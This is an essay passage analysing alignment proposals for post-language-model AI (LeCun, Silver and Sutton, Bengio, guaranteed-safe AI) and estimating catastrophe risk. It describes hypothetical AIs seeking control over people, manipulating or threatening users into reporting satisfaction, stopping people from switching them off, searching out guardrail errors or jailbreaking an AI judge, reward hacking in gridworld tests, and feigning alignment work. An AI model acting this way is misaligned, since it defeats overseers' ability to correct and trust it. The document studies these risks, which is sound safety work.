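Byrnes replied to the paper in a 2023 post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts the general architecture but objects to what LeCun puts in the intrinsic cost.

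LeCun suggests including equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each would give a capable system a reason to want control over people:

- *Hunger.* A robot that dislikes having a low battery may realise that its owners could refuse to recharge it. It would be safer from its own point of view if it controlled the charger.
- *Pain.* People might damage the robot or fail to protect it, so it has a reason to make sure they can't.
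- *Curiosity.* People might give it dull work, so it has a reason to arrange its own.

You could remove hunger and pain, but the system may need curiosity to learn at all. LeCun seems to agree, since he told Manyika that future AI should notice when it is unsure of a prediction and act to find out. In any case, Byrnes says that an ordinary task such as designing a better solar cell gives the system the same reason to seek control.

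In people, kindness and a wish to follow norms balance these drives, so a lot depends on whether programmers can write something similar into the cost. LeCun's paper offers only brief suggestions, such as making the system enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are happy, and find their pain unpleasant.

Byrnes tries to turn these suggestions into something a programmer could build. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether humans are nearby, joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it constantly. The network might give this scene the highest ratings for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain.

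He says the AI might do this, because the network would have to judge scenes unlike any it trained on, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike any the system had tried. Either could make a bad mistake, and the planner makes this worse because it looks for whatever scores best. An AI that gave high scores to films of happy people might find that strange textures in the picture raised the score further, and start making films full of them.

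A planner that searches through more plans is more likely to find a dangerous one that its guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, its mistakes are independent, and the planner would prefer dangerous plans if they were approved. A planner that considers 1,000 dangerous plans has about a 10% chance of finding one that the guardrail approves. If it considers 100,000, it will almost certainly find one.

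LeCun's planner could be worse than this, because it doesn't have to search at random. He wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change to a plan would change its cost, and keep changing the plan in the direction that lowers the cost most. Researchers use the same method to find *adversarial examples*, inputs that fool a network. In a July 2026 post, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes points to pictures that researchers made in 2015 by maximising an image classifier's output. The pictures are bizarre, and without an extra rule to keep neighbouring pixels similar, they would look like random static.

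LeCun's design does have an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning here. Byrnes notes that in most model-based RL, a penalty that has never been triggered has no effect on the system's goals. LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost to imagined states too, so a guardrail could rule out something the system had never done, provided the world model predicted it correctly and the guardrail recognised it.

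### LeCun's answer and some possible repairs

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered these objections in detail. He talked at length to Manyika about planning and curiosity, but didn't explain how guardrails would work. The closest he comes to an answer is his general view that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

Byrnes repeats in the July 2026 post that correction works only while systems can't resist it. One program learned to win at noughts and crosses on an infinite board by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The programmers could patch the exploit without making the program care about fair play. He points out that we have had such systems to study for decades and still don't know how to give one good intentions.

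This is a good reason not to rely on correction alone, but it doesn't show that correction will be useless. Developers had little reason to give a noughts-and-crosses program good intentions, so the fact that they didn't for decades is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests.

Readers of the 2023 post proposed several repairs, and Byrnes raised one himself.

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the ratings network more reliable. But people would then have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. The world model would also keep learning, so the meaning of those states could change while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed, and the guardrail could stop working.

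**Translate the states into words and slow down learning.** Another commenter suggested training separate networks to describe the world model's states in plain language, and letting the world model change slowly enough for people and safety checks to keep up. The commenter thought its higher levels might not change much in any five-year period. This could well make the system safer, but it would also give up much of the continual learning that Sutton and Byrnes say language models lack, so it isn't clear that anyone would want to build it.

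A third reader proposed starting with a network that already understands people. It would learn from video and text how people feel, and its judgement would serve as the planner's cost function. Byrnes said that this was just good practice for training the ratings network and did not address the hard problem. The modern version would be to let a language model judge the plans. Byrnes answers that a clever person who was paid to get high scores from such a judge, and had years to practise, would probably learn to jailbreak it. LeCun's planner could practise by simulating attempts internally, where nobody would see the failures.

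Byrnes thinks penalising unfamiliar plans may help, since the system's cost function is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. But the obvious ways of doing this would stop the system from learning or inventing anything new.

He is more hopeful about looking inside the critic. If researchers could read which outcomes the critic rates highly, they could compare those directly with the outcomes they want, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. The design should help a little, because its world model and critic are separate and researchers would know where to find each. In a language model, the equivalents, if they exist, are mixed together.

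### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They expect AI to learn mostly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as profits, exam results or energy use. They recognise that an agent maximising one such measurement wouldn't do what its users wanted, so they propose a reward that changes with the user's goal.

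In their plan, a neural network looks at what the user says and what is happening in the world, and produces the reward. If you ask the agent to improve your fitness, the network might combine your heart rate, sleep and step count. If you are learning Spanish, it might use your exam results. You also say how satisfied you are, and the network adjusts the reward accordingly. There are therefore two optimisations, one inside the other. With measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, a simple version would be:

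- the agent acts to maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- the reward network chooses the weights w to maximise the user's satisfaction with the result

Silver explained the attraction on a podcast, using the example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, people's distress would lead it to change course as soon as it made too many paperclips. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

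Byrnes responded within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for your step count could attach your fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force you to exercise and stop you from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for your Spanish results in five years could steal money to bribe the examiner. Also rewarding the agent for your satisfaction doesn't remove the problem, because it could threaten or manipulate you into saying you were satisfied.

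Byrnes also doubts that choosing among rewards helps. If the network can combine 100 measurements, but every combination is dangerous when a capable agent maximises it, then the network is still in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". His examples cover a few measurements and satisfaction, which isn't enough to show that every possible reward is dangerous. Still, Silver and Sutton need at least one safe reward, and they haven't shown that one exists.

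The plan would probably work well for weak agents. For example, if a fitness app pushes you too hard, you complain and it eases off. The plan is much less reassuring once the agent can predict and prevent your complaint.

This plan conflicts with LeCun's. LeCun wants a fixed intrinsic cost so that nothing can corrupt it, but then nobody can correct a mistake in it while the system is running. Silver and Sutton want people's feedback to correct mistakes, which gives the agent a reason to influence the feedback. A good design would have to accept correction without giving the system a reason to control who corrects it and how. Neither plan explains how to do this.

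Developers could give the system shorter-term goals, such as improving a user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might be safer, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a major benefit. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method, MONA, which aims to prevent long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes finds it too limiting for AGI, but a company that wanted a useful assistant more than an AGI might accept the limits.

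Sutton also may not want users to keep control permanently. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position and suggested that they might become our "successors". Someone who shares his technical aims may therefore not share his idea of a good outcome, though his views on succession don't make the technical plan wrong.

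### Systems that predict without acting

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would rather avoid building an agent at all. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world and answer questions without having goals in it. One part would come up with theories to explain the data. Another would use them to answer questions, giving more weight to the theories that were more probable:

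P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. In the example of the robot with the knife, suppose the most probable theory has a weight of 90% and predicts that the child will stay where she is, with a 0.1% risk of harm. Another theory has a weight of 10% and predicts that she will run towards the robot, with a 5% risk. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. With a limit of 0.5%, the guardrail would block the plan, even though the risk on the most probable theory alone is below the limit.

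This is a better guardrail than a single confident prediction, and it doesn't need a reward for making people happy, but it still needs a definition of harm. An agent searching for plans the guardrail approves would also look for the guardrail's mistakes, as it would with LeCun's.

The strongest objection is that a system without goals might be unable to do the work people want from AGI. Byrnes argues in his July 2026 post that solving hard problems requires planning towards a goal, and gives the moon landing as an example. He was responding to people who think RL agents might never want anything, but the argument also applies to Scientist AI. Finding a good theory may take years of deciding which ideas to pursue and which experiments to run. If Scientist AI makes those decisions based on what they lead to, it starts to look like a planner. If people make them, the system may be slower than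 an agent, and somebody will be tempted to ask it for the best next action and connect the answer to a robot.

I would not dismiss the idea on those grounds.

A system that only answered questions could still be very useful to scientists, including those working on alignment. The objection applies more strongly to the hope that everyone will settle for such a system when a competitor offers one that acts.

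### Systems that have to prove a plan is safe

Combining neural networks with symbolic software could make a system's reasoning easier to check. A network would suggest a plan, and ordinary software would accept the plan only if it came with a proof that it met certain rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes a general version with a world model, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system's behaviour meets that statement according to the world model.

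This deals well with one of Byrnes's objections. A strange input can fool a ratings network, but a correct proof checker rejects a bad proof however well the planner searches. It might be possible to prove, for example, that a robot arm will never exceed a certain speed near a person.

The proof holds only for the system's model of the world. If that model leaves out the child behind the sofa, the robot can still hit her even when the proof is flawless. Rules about speed and distance are also much easier to write precisely than rules against manipulating people, so a proof may be hardest to get where an AGI would be most dangerous. Checkable hybrids therefore look most promising for narrow jobs with good physical models, and much less promising for an AI that runs a company or does open-ended research.

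### Questions to ask about a proposed design

- **What exactly does the system minimise or maximise?** Byrnes asks for pseudocode, which is a fair request. "Human well-being" isn't something a program can calculate until somebody says how.
- **What would score best if a very capable system searched for years?** For an approval button, the answer might include threatening the person who presses it.
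- **Do the guardrails check every action?** Ask about reflexes, about consequences beyond the planning horizon, and about any module that can change the weights.
- **Who can correct the cost or reward, and what does the system gain by influencing them?** A fixed cost needs a way to fix mistakes, and an adjustable one needs protection from the system itself.
- **What happens when the system's concepts change?** A guardrail that worked with last year's world model may misread this year's.
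- **Has anyone tested the design on a system that could get round its guardrails?** Success with a robot that can't deceive anyone says little about one that can.
- **How much usefulness does the safety feature cost?** If the answer is "most of it", ask what would stop a competitor from leaving it out.

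## Judge how much present alignment work would carry over

If the successor to language models arrives late, researchers will have more years to prepare, but that time lowers the risk only if their work applies to the successor. Most alignment work is now on language models, and researchers disagree about how much of it would be useful for a different kind of system.

### Three views of the same evidence

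Greenblatt expects a lot of present alignment work to carry over. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, he names RLHF, interpretability (working out what a network is computing from its internal states) and control (protocols meant to keep a system safe even if it tries to subvert them). He accepts that MuZero and language models can be very different for alignment, but both are machine learning, and he thinks most of the techniques he works on would apply to AGI built either way.

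Byrnes finds it "baffling" to treat the two as continuous. He thinks the human brain works by machine learning too, so that label isn't very informative. He thinks it matters more that language models get most of their behaviour from human text, while MuZero gets all of its from reward.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) makes the most sweeping case that present alignment work won't carry over. The classic worry is about systems that model the world, plan in secret and outwit people, and humans are the only known example. Optimists reply that language models show no sign of a hidden planner. Ruthenis agrees, but concludes that language models aren't AGI in the making. He argues that studying them to learn about AGI is like studying the digit-recognising networks of the 2010s to learn how a chatbot works, just because both are called AI. He thinks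 the properties that make language models safe also stop them from inventing whole new sciences, so removing that limit would remove the safety too.

He is particularly worried about a researcher who correctly concludes that current systems are safe, and later remembers the conclusion but not the reasons. The researcher then fixes a limitation with a small change to the design. The change removes one of the reasons the systems were safe, but the researcher still thinks of the result as a language model and doesn't check whether it is still safe.

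A later reviewer of the post agreed that the theories that predict catastrophe from AGI also predict roughly the level of alignment we see today, so today's good behaviour is little evidence against them. The reviewer expects catastrophe only when an AI pursues a complex goal, works in situations that developers can't simulate well and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and is capable enough to make such a mistake. The reviewer thinks no current system meets all three conditions. But the reviewer called it unfair to say that current AI provides no relevant evidence, because its general methods probably capture some of the brain's key algorithms. Ruthenis conceded to another critic that his title might not have been the most accurate.

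The incidents of 2026 don't refute Ruthenis, since he was vouching for the training methods of 2023, before developers added so much RL. They even resemble his story about the small change. But they count against the claim in his title, because language models have begun to show some failures he expected only from another kind of system.

A language model's failures may therefore carry over to a successor more readily than its good behavior. The good behavior may come from human text, which a successor might never learn from. But if the model cheats because cheating earns reward, a successor that also learns from reward would have the same incentive to cheat, without human text to counteract it. Some failures won't carry over, though, because the model learned them from people.

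### What each method depends on

| Method | What it uses in a language model | Pure reinforcement learner | World-model planner | Hybrid with a language model inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | A stock of human-like behaviour to choose from | Absent | Absent | Present in the language model only |
| Interpretability | Internal states that match concepts people know | Present in small game networks | Present, but harder to read in abstract models | Present, though researchers must also explain how the parts interact |
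| Readable reasoning | Thinking in words | Absent | Absent, though some planners predict pictures | Present only for the language model's share of the thinking |
| Behavioural evaluation | Weights that stay fixed after the test | Absent if it keeps learning | Absent if it keeps learning | Absent if it keeps learning |
| AI-assisted oversight | Work that a trusted AI can follow | Actions only | Actions, and perhaps predictions | Actions and some reasoning |

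### Preference training

Before preference training was applied to chatbots, researchers in the 2010s used it to train simulated robots from human judgements, so the technique can be used on a pure reinforcement learner. It also went wrong there. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching.

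The technique's good record with chatbots depends on mild training, which Byrnes thinks would leave a brain-like system incapable. Greenblatt is right that developers could use the technique again, but that record is weak evidence of how well it would work on such a system.

### Interpretability without text

There is better evidence that interpretability would carry over, because researchers have tried it on networks that never learned from text. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban purely from reward. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the game board. The researchers found the network's plan in 59 of them. A high value on a square in one of these channels meant that a box or the player would later move from that square in a particular direction.

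Erasing what those 59 channels stored cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not only due to the number of channels erased. The researchers could change the network's move 88% of the time by editing the channels for box and player movements. They found the same kind of structure in four other networks.

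This is close to what one would want from a successor, because people could read and change its plan before it acted, even if it wrote out no reasoning. But the plan was easy to recognise partly because the network's memory had the same layout as the board. Nobody knows what a plan to mislead a programmer would look like, and even in this small network 21 channels remain unexplained.

World models are readable to some extent too. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that had learned to predict the screen in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a fact from a network's internal states. In Breakout, the best probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect, but its vertical position with an R² of only 0.58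 and 0.57. They also located the paddle almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so that result shows little about the models.

Zhang then pushed IRIS's internal states in the direction each probe had found, and bigger pushes changed the model's predictions more. This suggests that IRIS uses the information, although a push in a random direction might also have changed its predictions.

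LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the JEPA, is harder to interpret than IRIS because it predicts only abstract summaries, not images that a person can look at. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) attached a probe to V-JEPA 2 that sorted its internal states into eight symbols, and compared videos of different actions. The mix of symbols differed reliably between actions, but a symbol carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action shown. One bit is enough to tell two equally common actions apart. Liu thinks the mixes overlap because the actions share physical structure. But a safety researcher would want to know what outcome the system expects, and this probe is far from showing that.

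A model's internal picture of its environment can also be wrong. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *world2vec* that a world model can be good at control without capturing how its environment works. Their model learns from observations and actions, without reward. They report that it reproduces the true dynamics over long periods with at most a tenth of the parameters of three competing models. If this works beyond their benchmarks, developers could build a planner whose world model is accurate enough to be worth inspecting.

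*General agents contain world models* (2025) infers what an agent has learned about its environment from the agent's behavior, without access to the network's internals. This method could help with any kind of successor, but it is designed to recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the model the agent uses to make choices. It might show that a system understands its overseers without showing whether it plans to deceive them.

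If the paradigm changed, researchers would keep their probes and interventions, but they would have to work out from scratch what the internal states mean. They might have to do this repeatedly if the new system kept learning.

### Tests that lean on written reasoning

Behavioural evaluation seems to depend least on how a system works, because testers can observe anything that acts. But they often rely on the model's written reasoning to interpret what it does.

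Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles designed in 2017 for reinforcement learning agents. Each agent gets a visible reward, and in some puzzles a hidden score also measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a tile can shut the agent down, and the hidden score depends on whether the agent resists. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did extremely well, but in its reasoning it mistook the tile for something to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

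A pure reinforcement learner could get the same score for an equally bad reason, and testers would have no written reasoning to read. They could vary the puzzle to find the reason, but that takes many more tests, and they would have to guess what the learner had misunderstood. Losing readable reasoning would therefore also make behavioural tests less informative.

### Oversight by other AIs

An overseer can be a different kind of system from the one it watches. A language model could check the code, emails and payments of a successor that had never been trained on human text. Control could carry over better than preference training, since it doesn't assume that the system has human-like motives. But it does assume that the overseer can tell what an action will lead to. Byrnes objects that a supervisor can't judge decisions that draw on six months of learning it hasn't shared, and this objection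 is stronger when the two systems don't think in similar terms.

### What happened the last time

The field has already changed paradigms once. Much of the technical safety work of the 2010s was about RL agents in games and toy worlds, and the focus then shifted to language models. Some of the older ideas carried over much better than others.

Preference training became a standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In debate, AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, and amplification breaks a hard judgement into easier ones. Both date from 2018, and researchers still study them as ways to oversee language models.

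Impact measures have carried over less well. They penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to, for instance by making certain states unreachable. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described them as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the environment to be observable. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted one for language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

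Interest in specification gaming faded, then returned with RLVR. A well-known early example was a boat in a video game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The gridworlds include a simple version that rewards the agent for stepping onto arrow tiles when the designers want it to complete laps. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one tile, and continued even after noting that it was going back and forth.

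The prompt hadn't mentioned laps, so the model may have failed simply because it didn't know it was supposed to complete them. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48, about the maximum, without that instruction. So not knowing the task explains part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

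They also trained smaller language models on the puzzles with RL. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. Unlike an agent that starts out moving at random, these models were already competent enough to find a rewarding habit quickly, and they settled into it before discovering the safer one. Encouraging them to explore didn't solve the problem.

In this history, problems carried over more reliably than solutions, so a list of known failures from today's models should be useful later even if the fixes aren't. But this is evidence from only one change of paradigm, and that change was favourable because language models are trained on human text. A move to brain-like AGI would remove that advantage. It could also make some of the neglected work of the 2010s more relevant than much of what researchers have done since.

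### Hybrids as test systems

Present alignment work has a better chance of carrying over if, as Greenblatt thinks likely, the successor grows out of language models. Developers might add heavier reinforcement learning first, then weights that keep changing during use, then a separate planner. Researchers could study the system after each addition.

One of Byrnes's readers prefers this path because it would give researchers systems to test that have most, but not all, of a superintelligence's dangerous abilities. The reader admits that the last step would still be frightening. The first complete learning agent would be the first real test of the methods developed on its predecessors, and those methods might fail.

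Byrnes thinks a language model that reached AGI would probably have lost what makes it safe now. That is partly a reason to study the stages in between, because researchers can measure a gradual loss, as Anthropic did on a small scale with RL on flawed tasks. He also argues that such models would invent the more dangerous kind of AI anyway, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people. Better tests on hybrids wouldn't solve that problem.

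The stages are informative only if somebody checks the right things. Ruthenis's forgetful researcher would be safer if testers recorded what every safety result depended on. For example, a monitor that catches sabotage by reading the model's reasoning must be retested as soon as the model does more of its thinking without words. If a system keeps learning, testers could save a copy each month and run the same tests on every copy to see how its behaviour changes.

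A hybrid could also look more familiar than it is. If a planner made the decisions and the language model only described them, the system would produce fluent, reasonable explanations that played no part in its choices. Researchers could test for this by editing the text and checking whether the actions changed. If they didn't, the text would be no better a safeguard than no written reasoning at all, and might be worse because people would be inclined to trust it.

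## Combine dates and difficulty into one estimate of risk

The off-ramp claim pushes risk down by making dangerous AI later, and may push it up by making that AI harder to align. A very small model is enough to compare the two effects. Let *A* be the chance that AI capable of a catastrophe has arrived by a given date. Let *M* be the chance that, once it has arrived, misalignment leads to a catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control. Then:

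risk by that date = A × M

Every value of A and M below is illustrative unless it comes from a named person.

### When the later AI is the bigger risk

Imagine two worlds. In one, language models reach AGI. In the other they can't, and a successor gets there instead. The second world is riskier if A(successor) × M(successor) is larger than A(LLM) × M(LLM), which is the same as:

M(successor) / M(LLM) > A(LLM) / A(successor)

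The left side is the danger of the successor divided by the danger of language models. The right side is the probability that dangerous AI has arrived if language models are enough, divided by the probability that it has arrived if they are not.

Suppose the chance of arrival by 2035 is 80% if language models are enough and 30% if they aren't. (Alexander's rule gives 20% to 50% for the second figure, depending on the size of the missing advance and the lag.) The successor would then have to be about 2.7 times as dangerous for the risk by 2035 to be the same in both cases. If the chances by 2100 are 99% and 90%, it would have to be only 1.1 times as dangerous.

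Now suppose M is 10% for a language model and 30% for a successor. The risk by 2035 is then 8% if language models are enough and 9% if a successor is needed, so it hardly matters which is true. By 2100 the risks are 10% and 27%. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the off-ramp claim is bad news, because one is thinking about the next decade and the other about the century.

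LeCun thinks a successor would be easier to control than a language model, which makes the left side of the condition less than 1. The right side is at least 1 unless the successor would arrive sooner than a language model would have, so on his view the off-ramp claim lowers the risk at every date. Someone who puts M(LLM) above 37.5% can't think the off-ramp claim raises the risk by 2035 on these dates, because the successor would have to be 2.7 times as dangerous, and M can't exceed 100%.

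### What the extra years are worth

If the extra years of preparation halve M(successor) to 15%, the risk by 2100 falls from 27% to 13.5%, not far above the 10% for language models.

This is too generous, though, because a successor that arrives in 2032 allows few extra years for preparation. If only successors that arrive after 2035 benefit, the risk by 2100 is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 18%. To match the language-model figure, preparation would have to cut M for those later successors to about 1.5%. Extra time lowers the risk considerably in this model, but it offsets a threefold difference in difficulty only if the preparation goes extremely well.

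*My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts Alexander published in June 2026, gives some idea of how much safety work could achieve. He puts the chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would want to do so at 20% given how much companies currently do about safety, and at 50% if companies did only what normal corporate incentives encourage. He also thinks the chance would differ by 20 percentage points between a really good alignment team with years to work and a mediocre, rushed one. So halving M is within the range he considers possible. But he is mostly thinking about descendants of today's models, and it's unclear how much of that work would carry over to whatever replaces language models.

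The model also leaves out a benefit of waiting. Decades without a catastrophe are worth something even if one comes eventually, but a single risk figure for 2100 doesn't count them. Alexander, who thinks pausing AI would mostly postpone the problem, makes the same point when he writes that calculations about a pause "don't give points for delay".

Waiting also has dangers. Alexander offers what he calls fake numbers for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that we destroy ourselves with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. If the successor to language models arrives late, we would be exposed to the same dangers for longer, assuming AI would have protected us from them.

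### If language models build the successor

The two worlds considered so far, one where language models reach AGI and one where a successor does, may overlap. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models that reached AGI would probably build the successor themselves, so we would still face the successor's risks.

To include this, suppose there is a 50% chance that an AGI built from a language model, having caused no catastrophe itself, builds a successor before anyone has solved the successor's alignment. That successor is as dangerous as any other, so:

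M(LLM) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.235

The first term is the original risk from the language model. The second is the chance of surviving it, times the chance of an unaligned successor, times the chance that this successor causes a catastrophe.

| Assumptions | 2035, language models are enough | 2035, they aren't | 2100, language models are enough | 2100, they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is 10% and 30% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 27% |
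| Extra years halve M for successors after 2035 | 8% | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| Language-model AGI builds an unaligned successor half the time | 19% | 9% | 23% | 27% |
| Both changes | 19% | 9% | 23% | 18% |

(The 2035 figures in the last two rows assume that the language model builds its successor quickly.)

The gap in 2100 shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 4 because the world with capable language models becomes more dangerous. Its risk by 2035 is now twice that of the world where language models fail. It would also be riskier in 2100 if the chance of building an unaligned successor were above about 64%. With both changes, it is riskier in 2100 even without that higher chance, because only the world where language models fail gets extra years before the successor arrives.

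Byrnes also expects a language model that reached AGI to have lost what makes it safe now. If that loss raised the model's own risk from 10% to 20%, M(LLM) would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 32%, compared with the successor's 30%. The off-ramp claim would then be good news at every date.

These two arguments from Byrnes weaken the alarming inference, because they suggest that the risk would be high either way. His case for taking successors seriously still holds, but the comparison with language models is much weaker.

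The 50% is a guess, and the risk estimate depends heavily on it. Alexander gives a reason to put it lower. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve alignment, since a company could run millions of copies of it for centuries of subjective time. If language models reached that level before a more dangerous kind of AI existed, they might work out how to align it in advance.

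He also lists reasons to doubt this. Alignment is partly philosophical, and companies will mostly train AI on tasks with clearer answers and more commercial value. A misaligned model might also pretend to work on the problem while deliberately failing. He is optimistic overall, but says he probably doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

### Where five positions fall

LeCun and Byrnes accept much the same premise about language models, but they disagree with each other about risk more than either disagrees with many people who reject that premise. Their dates don't explain this. *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024) reports that LeCun thought world models could get us to human-level AI in "a decade or so", or around 2034. That is also Alexander's median date for AGI, and it falls within the "five to 10 years" that Hassabis gave in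 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun's more recent remarks suggest a later date, but if he still holds a similar view, a low M must be the main reason he is calm.

Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but not this confidence. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, he called LeCun's reassurance circular, because LeCun assumes that people will always set the agenda for AI and then concludes that they will. Everyone would like a brilliant assistant with no wish to dominate, but the question is whether anyone can build one. Marcus thought that nobody had any idea whether superintelligent machines would try to dominate us, and that such machines weren't close.

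In July 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%", well above his estimate a month earlier. P(doom) is the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Marcus distinguishes extinction from an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, which he considers much more likely. He raised his estimate because he worried that a powerful and reckless owner, and he named Elon Musk, might spread a poorly controlled AI around the world, not because he had become more worried about scheming machines. Such an AI wouldn't have to be very intelligent, so much of his 3% doesn't depend on AGI arriving.

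When Liron pressed him for a figure in early 2026, Byrnes said he would pick 90% if he had to, with "all sorts of caveats", and he gave no end date. He doubts that language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, though he later said he didn't really know what taking over the world requires. His pessimism is mostly about the AI that succeeds them. He shares the common worry that good AIs might fail to protect us from bad ones, but he also expects that there won't be any good ones once AIs become powerful enough.

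Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is a recent example of a researcher who expects language models to reach superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If he thought dangerous AI had an 80% chance of arriving in that time, his M would be at least 12.5%. At a 50% chance, it would be at least 20%. He may not be typical, since many of his colleagues don't publish a number, but Byrnes describes LLM-focused researchers in general as settling on roughly 50% or less, which he finds bizarrely optimistic.

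| Person | When dangerous AI might arrive | M | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Perhaps the mid-2030s, perhaps later | Very low | "Zero concerns" about extinction |
| Marcus | Not soon | Unknown | About 3% for extinction, mainly through a reckless owner |
| Byrnes | Sooner or later | Very high without new alignment methods | 90%, with no end date |
| Alexander | AGI 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | 20% | About 20% overall |
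| Hubinger | Quite possibly within a decade | At least 10% | Over 10% for extinction within a decade |

Of the five, only Alexander gives both parts of the calculation, and his dates need some care. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, but his M applies to AI past the "point of no return", when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten.

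If the time between AGI and the point of no return doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, there is at least a 12.5% chance that AGI comes by 2027 and the point of no return follows within ten years. There is roughly another 6% chance that AGI comes between 2027 and 2034 and the point of no return follows within three years. Together, these give at least a 19% or so chance of reaching the point of no return by 2037. The actual chance could be higher and still be well below his chance of AGI by then, which is over 50%. Using the date of AGI as the date of danger could therefore considerably overstate his near-term risk.

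### Mistakes that change the answer

The most common mistake is to compare estimates with different end dates. Hubinger's minimum of 10% covers ten years, while Byrnes's 90% has no end date. If M is 90% for a successor with a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, the risk by then is 27%. That is 2.7 times Hubinger's minimum, rather than nine times.

The estimates cover different outcomes, too. Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, while Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Including those cases raises his figure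 from 20% to 44%.

People also tend to treat the off-ramp claim as certain once they have accepted it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that language models can't reach AGI and gives a successor an M of only 1%. By 2035 the successor contributes 0.9 × 0.3 × 1%, or 0.27%, to their estimate of risk. The remaining 10% chance that language models do reach AGI contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × 10%, or 0.8%. Three quarters of the risk therefore comes from language models reaching AGI, which this person considers unlikely. Byrnes has built his research on the expectation that language models won't reach AGI, but he says he is "just not that confident" that they won't, and he endorses thinking very hard about what happens if they do.

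For the same reason, you can't use an overall forecast as A(successor). On the dates above, someone who gave language models an even chance of reaching AGI would put the chance of dangerous AI arriving by 2035 at 55%. That figure is the average of 80% and 30%, so it is wrong for both worlds.

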